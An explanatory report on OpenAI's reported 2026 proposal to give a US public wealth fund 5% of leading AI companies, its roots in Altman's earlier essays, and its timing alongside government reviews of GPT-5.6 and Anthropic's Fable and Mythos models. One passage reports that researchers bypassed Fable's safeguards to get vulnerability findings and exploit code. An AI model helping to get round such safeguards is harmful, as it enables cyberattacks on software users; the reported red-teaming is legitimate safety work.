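# OpenAI's July 2026 proposal to give a US public wealth fund 5% of leading AI companies

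## What did OpenAI propose in July 2026?

On July 2, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had discussed giving the United States government 5% of its shares. Reporter Cristina Criddle cited two people familiar with the talks. By their account, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also proposed that every other leading American AI developer give up a similar share. The shares would go into a fund resembling Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend out of oil money. Neither the White House nor OpenAI had confirmed the terms on the record when the story appeared, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Most of what is publicly known about the proposal therefore comes from journalists' accounts of private conversations, and those accounts differ in places.

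An equity stake is a share of the ownership of a company. The value of a 5% stake rises if the company prospers and can fall to nothing if it fails. A government that accepts a billion dollars' worth of shares instead of cash therefore can't know what they will eventually be worth.

OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange in July 2026, so its valuation, the price investors put on the whole company, came from its latest funding round. That sale of shares to private investors had priced the company at $852 billion in March. At that price, 5% comes to roughly $42.6 billion, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* calculates. Nolan (2026), in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI*, noted on June 9 that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had both filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's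 first sale of shares to the public and the usual way onto a stock exchange. A listing thus looked fairly close when the Financial Times published its story, but in September Fortune reported that Altman had confirmed OpenAI would not go public in 2026.

A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a state owns. OpenAI prefers the name "public wealth fund", which it used in an April 2026 policy paper for a fund that would hold AI-related assets and pass the returns to citizens. A public wealth fund is one kind of sovereign wealth fund, but an ordinary sovereign wealth fund may keep its gains for the treasury or spend them however the government chooses.

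### The terms as reported

The commentary *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* quotes the Financial Times, which attributed the 5% figure to Altman and reported that he "has suggested a stake of this size in early conversations with the administration". CTV News' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, a Reuters dispatch, also gives the figure as 5%. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives 5% as the maximum in its headline and a range of 1–5% in its summary.

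Axios' *Trump* (2026) had reported that range about a month earlier, in early June, when people in the industry who liked the idea of a public stake were discussing figures between 1% and 5%. Tom's Hardware was therefore wrong to call Altman's 5% the smallest figure to date for public ownership of the sector. The Financial Times added that Altman himself had suggested a figure of this size to the administration. The safest reading is probably that he used the 5% figure and that nobody had ruled out a lower one.

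OpenAI would donate the shares. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, which broke the news of the talks in early June, had already described discussions about firms voluntarily ceding shares. The company's existing owners would bear the cost. If OpenAI created new shares for the fund, enough to make up 5% of the enlarged total, everyone else's percentage would shrink by a twentieth, which investors call dilution. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business and holds about 26% of it, would drop to about 24.7%. An ordinary funding round also dilutes existing owners, but the company receives cash in exchange. Alternatively, an existing owner could give the fund shares it already held and bear the whole cost itself. The reported terms do not specify which of these OpenAI had in mind.

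The proposal also involved other AI companies. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Floats Giving Government 5% Share in Company* cites a Financial Times report that the other contributors could include Anthropic, Meta and Google. None of the three had indicated that it would take part. A month earlier, a person familiar with the matter had told NOTUS that Anthropic was not talking to the administration about equity, and Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* cites a CNBC report to the same effect. The plan's reliance on other companies is a weakness, at least as the plan has been described. Altman could offer a stake in OpenAI, subject to the agreement of its board and owners, but he had no say over shares in the other companies. They would have to consent, or a law would have to compel them.

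OpenAI's executives pointed to the Alaska Permanent Fund, a state-owned corporation that Alaskans created by constitutional amendment in 1976 and that received its first money a year later. It takes in oil revenue, pays residents an annual dividend and helps finance the state budget. OpenAI's plan resembles it most closely in paying every resident on the basis of a public claim on a valuable industry. The main difference is that Alaska's fund receives money, which it can invest in anything, while OpenAI's would receive shares in AI companies and could pay citizens only if those companies distributed profits or the fund sold some of its shares. OpenAI's April paper, in the passage that NOTUS quotes, described a broader portfolio that would also include firms that adopt AI companies' products. It left policymakers and companies to work out together how to seed the fund, and the 5% donation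 looks like OpenAI's answer.

### Whom Altman approached

The Financial Times reported that Altman had discussed the stake with President Donald Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In mid-June, *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) cited people familiar with the talks and reported that Bessent favored using AI shares to seed Trump accounts, which are tax-favored investment accounts for American children. Lutnick preferred to put any shares in a type of sovereign wealth fund. Only Lutnick's version looks much like Alaska's fund. Under Bessent's, the shares would go into many individual accounts, and adults without children would presumably get nothing directly. OpenAI does not seem to have insisted on either. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* cites a person familiar with the matter who said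 the conversations were very preliminary, and it mentions Trump accounts "or some other vehicle" as ways to give households a share.

Altman had also spoken to Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, in the first week of June, just after Sanders had announced a plan for the public to take 50% of the large AI companies. This is the best documented of the conversations because both sides talked about it afterwards. *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Altman asked for the meeting, which took place in Sanders's Senate office and lasted nearly an hour. People with knowledge of the conversation said Altman told Sanders that he also wanted the public to have equity in AI companies and would like to work with him on the general idea, but could not support 50%.

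Altman called his conversation with Sanders "great" and added that the two did not agree on everything. Sanders's spokesman, Jeremy Slevin, said that Altman had committed to none of the senator's main points. One of those was a 50% public stake, which Sanders wanted so that the public would have decision-making power. He also objected to the AI industry's growing spending on elections. Sanders and Altman agreed that the public should own part of these companies but disagreed over whether it should own enough to run them, so the Financial Times's mention of Sanders is not evidence that he backed the 5% plan.

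During the same visit to Washington, Altman met congressional leaders of both parties and Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science and technology adviser. Cappelletti and Kim do not report what he said about equity in those meetings, though Axios wrote that he had pushed the idea on Capitol Hill that week.

### How much of this anyone confirmed

On-the-record statements show that Trump liked the general idea and that OpenAI had publicly argued for something like it, but none of them mentions 5%. On June 5 Trump told reporters aboard Air Force One that there were "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public", and that his administration was talking about it. He said that executives of leading AI companies would visit the White House to discuss the idea, probably the following week. Vice President JD Vance said that the president preferred equity to cash payouts. When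 NOTUS asked OpenAI about the talks in June, a spokeswoman referred the reporters to the April paper, which recommends a public wealth fund. The passage NOTUS quotes from the paper gives no percentage.

Anonymous sources described the 5% figure, the matching contributions from other companies and the Alaskan model. Reuters said it could not immediately verify the Financial Times's account. OpenAI declined to comment to the Financial Times, and the White House did not immediately respond. Axios had its own source, who described the talks and the aim of bringing in other labs, and NOTUS had relied on three people a month earlier. These accounts agree on a fair amount, but some of the same people may have spoken to more than one newsroom. The evidence that talks took place is about as strong as anonymous reporting can provide, since the president had publicly said much the same, but the evidence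 for the exact percentage is weaker.

Nobody claimed that the talks had got far. The Financial Times described them as conceptual and early-stage, and several of NOTUS's sources had warned in June that a deal might never come together.

Some headlines made the proposal sound firmer than it was. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI had "reportedly offered" Washington a stake, and *OpenAI Offers US Government a 5% Equity Stake* (Torres, 2026) dropped the "reportedly". A business offer normally has terms that the other side can accept, but no signed offer existed, and the government had nothing to sign in July. The CTV News headline, in which OpenAI "may hand Trump" the stake, is also misleading, because the structure the Financial Times described would put the shares in a public fund, not at the president's personal disposal.

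Torres also values the stake at about $15 billion, based on an outdated valuation of $300 billion. At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, it would be worth about $43 billion. In the same article, Torres describes OpenAI as still restructuring and needing regulators' support to finish. OpenAI had completed that restructuring in 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders) under the foundation's control. Altman therefore cannot have been seeking Washington's help with the restructuring in the summer of 2026.

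### What nobody specified

Voting rights are the largest gap in the proposal. Companies can issue voting shares, whose holders help choose directors and decide major questions, or non-voting shares, which carry only the financial benefit and would make the fund a passive investor. The Next Web points out that OpenAI would have to decide which kind the fund got, and perhaps renegotiate the provisions that give the foundation control. Even with full voting rights, a 5% holder could not outvote the foundation, but a shareholder can also have special rights. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the government already has a golden share in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto certain decisions, such as closing a plant, whatever its financial stake. A similar veto could give the fund more say over some decisions than far larger shareholders have, but it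 was unclear whether officials would ask AI companies for one.

No one named a manager for the fund either. That person or body would decide when to sell, how to use any voting rights, and how much to pay out each year. The disagreement between Bessent and Lutnick suggests that the administration had not yet decided whether there would be a single fund.

The proposal did not define which AI companies counted as "leading". Press reports named Anthropic, Google and Meta, and Reuters also sought comment from SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. Deutscher found no indication of whether the government would also want shares in younger, heavily funded laboratories such as Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs. Unlike a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, which are AI businesses, 5% of Google or Meta would include a great deal of advertising revenue that has little to do with the AI boom. The contribution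 could instead cover only their AI divisions, but shares in those divisions do not trade separately and would be hard to price.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI would have given its 5% if other labs refused to join. Axios describes their participation as a goal, which is weaker than a condition. The plan could have begun with OpenAI alone if its contribution was unconditional, but if OpenAI required its competitors to contribute too, any one of them could have stopped the plan by refusing.

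The Financial Times's sources gave no timetable for an agreement or a first payment to citizens, perhaps partly for legal reasons. NOTUS's sources had said in June that the mechanism for handing shares to the government was unclear and could be an obstacle, and Axios wrote that a deal would likely require an act of Congress.

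## Where did the idea come from?

Altman published his most detailed version of the idea in 2021, after arguing for more than three years that Americans should own a share of their country's growth. It would have applied to every large American company, whether or not the company worked on AI, and because it was a tax, it would have needed an act of Congress.

### From a share of GDP to a tax paid in shares

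Altman published a first version of the idea on his blog on November 27, 2017, when he was president of the startup investor Y Combinator. *American Equity* proposed giving every adult citizen a yearly share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. Payments would start at a few hundred dollars a year and rise to a total of 10–20% of GDP once GDP per person had doubled. Altman compared the arrangement to a joint-stock company, whose owners all gain when the business does well. The comparison is loose, since citizens would have received cash that the government first had to raise, not shares. He discussed funding mainly in a footnote, where he suggested taxing capital and labor at the same rates and perhaps replacing some aid programs.

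Altman (2021) came closer to proposing real ownership in "Moore's Law for Everything", an essay he published on March 16, when he was already running OpenAI. Moore's law is the observation that computer chips double in power for the same price about every two years. Altman expected AI to cut the cost of most goods in a similar way by taking over the labor that goes into them. He expected wages to fall too, which would shrink the revenue governments could raise by taxing them. He wanted to tax companies and land instead, because he thought they would hold most of the wealth.

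His American Equity Fund would have collected two taxes every year. Companies above an unspecified valuation would have paid 2.5% of their market value in their own shares, and owners of private land would have paid 2.5% of its value in dollars. All citizens over 18 would have received cash and company shares each year, to use however they wanted.

Altman estimated that each adult would get about $13,500 a year after a decade. He started with US companies worth $50 trillion and private land worth $30 trillion, assumed that both would double in value in ten years, and took off 15% because the tax would depress prices. A 2.5% tax on the remaining $136 trillion would raise $3.4 trillion, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults. About three-eighths of the money would come from land. The estimate is a little high because it counts every company, and Altman meant to exempt the smaller ones.

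Under Altman's plan, companies could pay the tax by issuing new shares, which would dilute their existing owners a little every year. A private company with more than $1 billion in annual revenue could let the tax build up for a limited time until it went public, or settle in cash if it stayed private for long. A company that moved abroad would still owe the tax if enough of its revenue came from America. A constitutional amendment would limit the rates so that voters could not keep raising their own payments. Citizens could not borrow against future distributions. The full 2.5% would apply only after GDP had grown by half, which had last taken 13 years. Altman admitted that companies might respond by paying money out to shareholders instead of investing it, but he offered no remedy.

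He thanked Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, among others, for reading drafts. Both helped found Anthropic the same year, and it became OpenAI's closest rival. They knew of the idea early, though they did not necessarily endorse it.

In 2022 Altman discussed the essay with William Gale, a tax specialist at the Brookings Institution, at a seminar held by GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy. The transcript, GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), shows that Gale loved the aim of making everybody an owner but worried about how the tax would be run. If the government taxed only companies and land, he said, people would move their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. Altman was willing to leave yachts untaxed, because a boat does not grow in value the way a company does. He thought a tax on companies would be far easier to run than a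 tax on each person's wealth, because a company has a share price. That argument works well for Amazon but less well for a company like OpenAI, whose price investors set only when they buy in.

Ben Garfinkel, another participant, asked why the government should hand out shares instead of money. Altman replied that someone given $3,000 would resent Jeff Bezos when Amazon's stock went up 25%, but would be delighted if they had been given an Amazon share instead. Gale expected little difference in the short run, though he thought people would be more likely to save shares than cash, which could build household wealth over ten or twenty years. Altman told the audience to take his technological predictions seriously but said his economic and policy ones were "probably bad".

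### The pitch to Trump and the dispute over a backstop

Altman took the idea to Trump in early 2025, soon after the president returned to office. NOTUS reports that he pitched it in a direct conversation and later raised it periodically with senior officials. CNBC also dates the talks to 2025, when Altman first proposed the idea, according to Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*. SiliconANGLE's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026), also citing CNBC, adds that by June 2026 White House officials had been discussing it with him for more than a year.

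These accounts do not give the terms of Altman's first pitch to Trump. He may have offered a donation from the start, a version of his 2021 tax, or only the general idea that the public should own part of the industry. The switch from a tax to a donation can therefore be dated only roughly, to between the 2022 seminar and June 2026, when CNBC reported that OpenAI would donate equity to the government.

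Altman had made his pitch months before the administration agreed, in August 2025, to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. His proposal therefore did not begin as an attempt to get ahead of a similar demand, though it looks rather like one. Trump's later enthusiasm for such stakes probably helped the idea along.

In November 2025, OpenAI got into trouble over a different kind of government involvement. The company planned to spend enormous sums on chips and data centers, much of it borrowed. Early that month its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that a federal backstop could help with the financing. A backstop here is a government promise to repay lenders if the borrower cannot, which makes borrowing cheaper because lenders take less risk. Friar soon withdrew the remark, and Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees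 for its data centers.

The administration did not want them either. On November 7, Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) quoted unnamed officials who said the administration was not considering a backstop and had no plans to.

With a backstop, taxpayers cover losses but get none of the profit if the borrowing pays off. With a donated stake, they get part of the profit and formally owe nothing if the company fails, although critics argue that owning a stake would put more pressure on the government to arrange a bailout. Altman had been talking to officials about equity since early that year, before the November dispute, so the 5% proposal was probably not his way of repairing the damage from it. The dispute may still have given OpenAI a reason to talk more publicly about what taxpayers would gain.

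### OpenAI's April 2026 paper

On April 6, 2026, OpenAI published the idea under its own name in a policy paper. The paper, which OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* summarizes, makes eleven economic proposals, including the Public Wealth Fund, portable benefits for workers, and a faster expansion of the electricity grid. Its nine other ideas concern safety and oversight, such as audits for the most capable models.

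The short passage on the fund promises every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no investments. The Decoder notes that the fund would pay its returns directly to citizens, regardless of their starting wealth.

The paper puts off the question of seed money. It does not specify a formula for contributions, a target size, or who would govern the fund, and it leaves open whether companies would have to contribute. In a hostile review, Tech Policy Press complained that the fund would work "through vague mechanisms", which seems fair.

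The paper's plan for a diversified portfolio is also hard to reconcile with the later proposal to donate shares. A fund that started with 5% of a few AI companies would be highly concentrated. To diversify as the paper describes, its managers would have to sell a good part of the donated shares and buy others, leaving citizens with less than 5% of the AI companies.

OpenAI's April 2026 paper also proposed tax changes. Directly before the fund, its summary lists a proposal to shift the tax system toward capital and "AI-driven gains", so that public programs survive if income from work shrinks. In 2021 Altman had proposed that companies pay a tax in shares, which citizens would receive. In the 2026 paper, taxes would instead support existing programs such as Social Security, and the wealth fund would get its money from somewhere else. Because the fund no longer depended on a tax, a voluntary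 donation could finance it.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the page that announced the paper, calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and a starting point for discussion. The company invited comments by email and offered research grants of up to $100,000, along with up to $1 million in credits for its models. By June 9 it had received more than 400 responses and closed the inbox. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* warned readers to suspect self-interest in anything a big technology company proposes, but described the paper as more visionary than what had come out of government, which the article more or less admits is a low bar. Still, OpenAI had now publicly committed itself to the principle that citizens should own part of the AI industry, and opposing that principle would have been awkward when a senator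 took it up eight weeks later.

### June 2026: Sanders, then Trump

Fortune (2026) reported that late on June 1, Sanders posted a video announcing a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares. In a Senate speech about the bill, according to Thomson Reuters, he called a public fund "not an original idea" and pointed to OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund and Anthropic's call for "national sovereign wealth funds".

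Sanders's bill and Altman's 2021 essay would both have compelled companies to hand over stock, which Altman's 2026 proposal would not. The 2021 tax could even have reached Sanders's figure of 50%, because giving up 2.5% of a company's shares every year would leave its original owners with half after about 27 years. But Altman would have distributed the shares to individual citizens, who could sell them, whereas Sanders wanted the public to hold them as a single block with power over the company.

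NOTUS published its account of Altman's private talks late on June 4. The next morning David Sacks, who had recently left his post as Trump's AI czar, attacked Sanders's plan as nationalization that would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. A few hours later Trump spoke to reporters on Air Force One. Lichtenberg (2026) describes this sequence in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* and notes that Altman had been pitching a government stake well before Sanders went public. The White House already knew of the idea when Sanders made it famous.

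Trump told the reporters that a public stake "almost becomes a partnership with the American public" and that it would "make 'em rich". His political argument was that if Americans benefited from AI's success, "they're gonna like it better". When a reporter asked about agreeing with a democratic socialist, he replied that on economics he and Sanders had "certain things that aren't that far apart". Axios, which reported these remarks, wrote that Trump had surprised technology executives by suddenly pushing the idea, although Altman is unlikely to have been one of them.

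Trump spoke of companies giving "pieces" to the public and said nothing about taking them, so Lichtenberg goes too far in reading the remarks as essentially an endorsement of Sanders's populist logic. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* more accurately distinguishes the compulsory tax Sanders proposed from the voluntary stakes Trump discussed. On that point Trump was much closer to Altman. Vance's statement that the president preferred equity to cash payouts also fits the argument Altman made in 2022 with his Amazon example, that people who own shares have a reason to want the company to do well.

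Trump had some reason to worry about whether people liked AI. NOTUS cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 55% of Americans expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and Lichtenberg describes growing hostility among Trump's own supporters, encouraged by Steve Bannon's program *War Room*. The industry was nervous too. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, said that week that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the leading AI laboratories. An executive who believed this might well prefer giving up 5% to losing 50%, although Altman had started making his case to Trump long before Sanders had a bill.

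It is unclear whether Trump's planned White House meeting with "all the big" AI developers took place. No agreement with the companies became public, Bessent and Lutnick still disagreed in mid-June, and Axios' source still called the talks very preliminary on July 2. If the meeting did take place, the participants evidently left the main terms open.

### What changed between 2021 and 2026

Altman kept the payment in shares and the promise that every citizen would benefit. He dropped or shrank almost everything else.

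| | American Equity Fund (2021) | Public Wealth Fund (April 2026) | Reported proposal (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who contributes | All companies above a certain valuation, and landowners | Not decided | OpenAI and other leading US AI companies |
| Compulsory? | Yes, by law | Not decided | No |
| How much | 2.5% of value every year | Not decided | Up to 5% of shares, apparently once |
| What citizens get | Cash and shares | Returns paid directly to them | Probably a dividend |

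A single 5% donation would transfer much less over time than the annual 2.5% tax that Altman once proposed. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, the tax would take about $21 billion in shares a year, so the donation is worth roughly two years of it. After ten years of the tax, a company's original owners would have given up about 22% of the company, and they would still be paying. The donation would give the fund a stake of at most 5%, which would shrink if the company later issued more shares and the fund did not buy any.

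The July proposal would also draw on far fewer contributors. The 2021 tax would have reached retailers, banks and oil companies, on the theory that AI would enrich businesses that used it as well as those that built it. OpenAI repeated that theory in April 2026 when it proposed investing in firms that adopt AI. Under the July proposal, those firms would contribute nothing, and neither would landowners, who accounted for more than a third of the money in Altman's 2021 estimate. A fund seeded only by AI developers would miss most of the gains from AI if those gains go to its users.

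Altman's 2026 proposal would give away 5% of OpenAI itself. The tax he proposed in 2021 would at first have fallen on other companies, because OpenAI was then private and its revenue was far below his $1 billion threshold. A donation also needs much less political agreement than a new tax on every large company in the country, particularly under a president who likes the government to own shares in companies and a Congress that shows little interest in such a tax.

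In 2021 Altman worried that businesses would move abroad or stay private to escape the tax, and he wrote rules to stop them. The 2026 proposal is voluntary, so a company could avoid it by declining, and the public would have no claim on that company.

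## How was the offer connected to the delay of GPT-5.6?

When the Financial Times reported the proposed 5% stake on July 2, 2026, OpenAI was waiting to release its newest model, GPT-5.6, to the general public. Six days earlier, OpenAI had limited the model to a small group of customers at the Trump administration's request. No source reports that OpenAI offered shares to get the model released, although some commentators concluded this from the timing. Altman had first pitched a stake to Trump more than a year earlier, but he was now discussing the shares and the model with some of the same officials, one of whom had just forced Anthropic to take two models off the market.

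### The executive order of June 2

In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) describe the government's new interest in model releases as a reversal. On its first day in office, the Trump administration had scrapped a Biden-era rule that made AI companies submit safety tests to the government. Officials grew more cautious as models became skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, which helps defenders fix them but also helps criminals and foreign spies break in. Anthropic's Mythos was one of the models that worried them. In April, Anthropic had chosen to share it only with selected partners, according to The Information.

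On June 2 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials until August 1 to set up a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for releasing "covered frontier models", those whose capabilities exceeded a certain threshold. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified. Under the framework, a developer could let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with the government.

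Companies would be free to decline. The order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause may be a compromise, since Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that infighting over how restrictive and compulsory the program should be had delayed the order for weeks.

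The most capable new models from Anthropic and OpenAI were ready during those 60 days, before the voluntary framework was due. Officials who wanted to slow a release in June had to rely on informal requests or older laws.

### How Anthropic lost two models for 18 days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On June 12 the Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either. As Fortune (2026) reported, the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including some Anthropic employees. Export law applies to them because it treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an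 export.

The order concerned foreigners and took effect at once. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all users, including its American customers.

A report by Amazon researchers had prompted the government to act. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reviewed the evidence and disputed that it was unusual. It said every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the government had banned Fable for something customers could already do with competing models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion,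 but it named the models it tested, so others could check. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic also said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

Anthropic got the models back by changing its safeguards and promising to cooperate. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests. On June 26 the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on June 30 that a license was "no longer required" for either model. Fable's users regained access the next day. Anthropic promised to give government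 testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with the testers, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and supply computing power for joint research, but its list of commitments does not mention equity.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". iFeng's *奥特曼撒谎？* (2026), a Chinese commentary whose title means "Is Altman lying?", quotes Lutnick reserving the right to reassess the licensing of these models if circumstances changed.

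Greenberg Traurig describes this episode as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds, and advised companies to prepare for the same thing happening to others. The Commerce Department used a power it already held to remove a product that was already on sale, and it could do the same to any developer with foreign customers or staff. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach "effectively a backdoor licensing regime", as Roytburg and Nolan report. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, complained that it had no consistent rules. After June 12, a company could no longer assume that refusing an informal request from Washington would only harm its relations with the government.

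### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been talking to the administration about GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic withdrew its models, according to Axios' source. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release. Gizmodo identifies them as the Office of the National Cyber Director, under Sean Cairncross, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, whom Altman had met in Washington in early June. Axios' source said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and denied that the government had suddenly become stricter. Axios also reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The controls on Anthropic had come three days after release.

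Lutnick spoke to Altman on Wednesday, June 24, and accounts of the conversation differ. Tom's Hardware says Lutnick warned Altman not to release GPT-5.6 to the public without approval from government agencies. Gizmodo says he advised against even the limited launch until other agencies had signed off. Axios' source said, more mildly, that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. In all three accounts he wanted agencies to approve the model first, which the executive order did not require. The limited launch went ahead two days later, so either the agencies signed off quickly or Lutnick relented.

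Altman told his staff about the plan that same Wednesday. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" and that he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later", The Information reported.

The preview began on June 26. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that around 20 organizations were approved. They could use all three versions of the model: Sol, the most powerful; Terra, for everyday work; and Luna, the cheapest. They used it through OpenAI's programming interface and its coding tool, Codex, so ordinary ChatGPT users had to wait. OpenAI told Fortune that it shared customers' names with the government, which gave feedback, and that the list would grow the following week.

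OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) attributes the restriction to the government's request and objects to this kind of process becoming the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. But OpenAI also justified a phased release on the grounds that Sol was much more capable than earlier models and that no set of tests could cover every way people might use it. OpenAI might therefore have released the model gradually even without a request, though probably not to a list of customers that officials had vetted.

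The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for testing the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. Public accounts give few details of what CAISI tested. Officials said they worried about the model's skill at cyberattacks and whether its safeguards were strong enough to prevent misuse.

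In OpenAI's own tests, Sol found bugs in the code behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not put together a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its internal safety policy. OpenAI also tested Sol on ExploitBench, where it was competitive with the earlier preview version of Mythos while producing about a third as much text. That result supports the description of Sol as "Mythos-like", at least for this kind of work.

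On the night of July 7, OpenAI announced that all three versions would go on general release on July 9. A source told Axios that the administration had given a "green light". A White House official rejected that phrase, saying, "No such permission is required or granted". The official said that the companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models, and that any testing or meetings were voluntary.

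The official was right about the executive order, which creates no power to approve or block a release. The statement is harder to reconcile with Altman's memo or with Lutnick's reported wish for approval. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, and so could call its decision voluntary, but had just seen what the Commerce Department could do to a company under another law.

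Altman discussed the review with CNBC on release day (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). He said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials including Lutnick and Bessent, but he did not describe the changes, which could have concerned the models, their safeguards or the terms of access. Altman supported government testing as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and he expected the next review to go more smoothly. He also called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). His tone was much warmer than in the June memo, though by then OpenAI had released GPT-5.6.

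### Did OpenAI offer shares to get its model released?

The suspicion rests mainly on timing and on the people involved. Tom's Hardware pointed out that news of the stake came six days after OpenAI delayed the full launch. OpenAI plainly wanted something from the government that week. Altman said he discussed the model with Lutnick and Bessent, and he had reportedly approached both men about the shares.

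The Financial Times also described a political motive. Its article opened by saying that OpenAI was trying "to clear political obstacles by securing financial buy-in from the Trump administration", as quoted in the German blog post *FT* (2026). The newspaper added that a stake "could help secure good relations". An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to win favor. Axios noted that, as a shareholder, the government would have a vested interest in decisions about whether to limit a release.

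Other outlets then described the motive in stronger terms. Caixin's *OpenAI提议向美国政府出让5%股份 以期缓解监管压力* (2026), a Chinese business news report, gives the purpose of the stake in its headline as easing regulatory pressure, and the line beneath mentions the limits on GPT-5.6 and the export controls on Anthropic. Nine days later, the iFeng commentary described OpenAI's dealings with Washington as a tacit exchange of interests and the 5% stake as a Trojan horse that would turn the referee into a shareholder, but it named no source for an exchange. The Financial Times had reported a general wish for better relations, and nothing in the passages these outlets relied on connects the shares to one model's release date.

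The six-day gap is weak evidence of a connection because it is the time between two publications. The conversations that two people described to the Financial Times had happened earlier, on dates that nobody has given. The delay cannot have given Altman the idea, which was already more than a year old. The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies*, citing NOTUS, reported in early June that he had raised it again with officials "in recent weeks".

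The delay could still have changed what he offered. The 5% figure was the top of the range under discussion in early June. He may have settled on it only late that month, when he most needed the administration's goodwill, or he may have had it in mind for months, and the public record is consistent with either.

The overlap in officials also has an ordinary explanation. Lutnick runs the department that imposes export controls and houses CAISI, and the executive order makes Bessent one of the officials in charge of designing the new framework. Both men would also be obvious people to consult about a national investment fund, so Altman would probably have discussed both subjects with them even if he saw no connection.

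Anthropic's experience is better evidence against an exchange. It faced a much harsher restriction than OpenAI and, by the accounts available in June, was not discussing equity with the administration. It still regained permission to offer Fable and Mythos, two days before the Financial Times's story and nine days before GPT-5.6's general release. A laboratory could evidently satisfy Lutnick with better safeguards and more access for government testers. OpenAI was already cooperating with CAISI, so it had little reason to think it also needed to give away shares.

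The offer of shares doesn't seem to have sped up the release either. On June 25 Altman hoped for a general release in a "couple of weeks", and it came two weeks later. No agreement about equity had become public by then. The offer was also a poor way to obtain a release within days, because it probably needed an act of Congress and OpenAI could not have delivered the shares in time. Lutnick could in principle have accepted a promise of shares, but no source reports that he asked for or received one.

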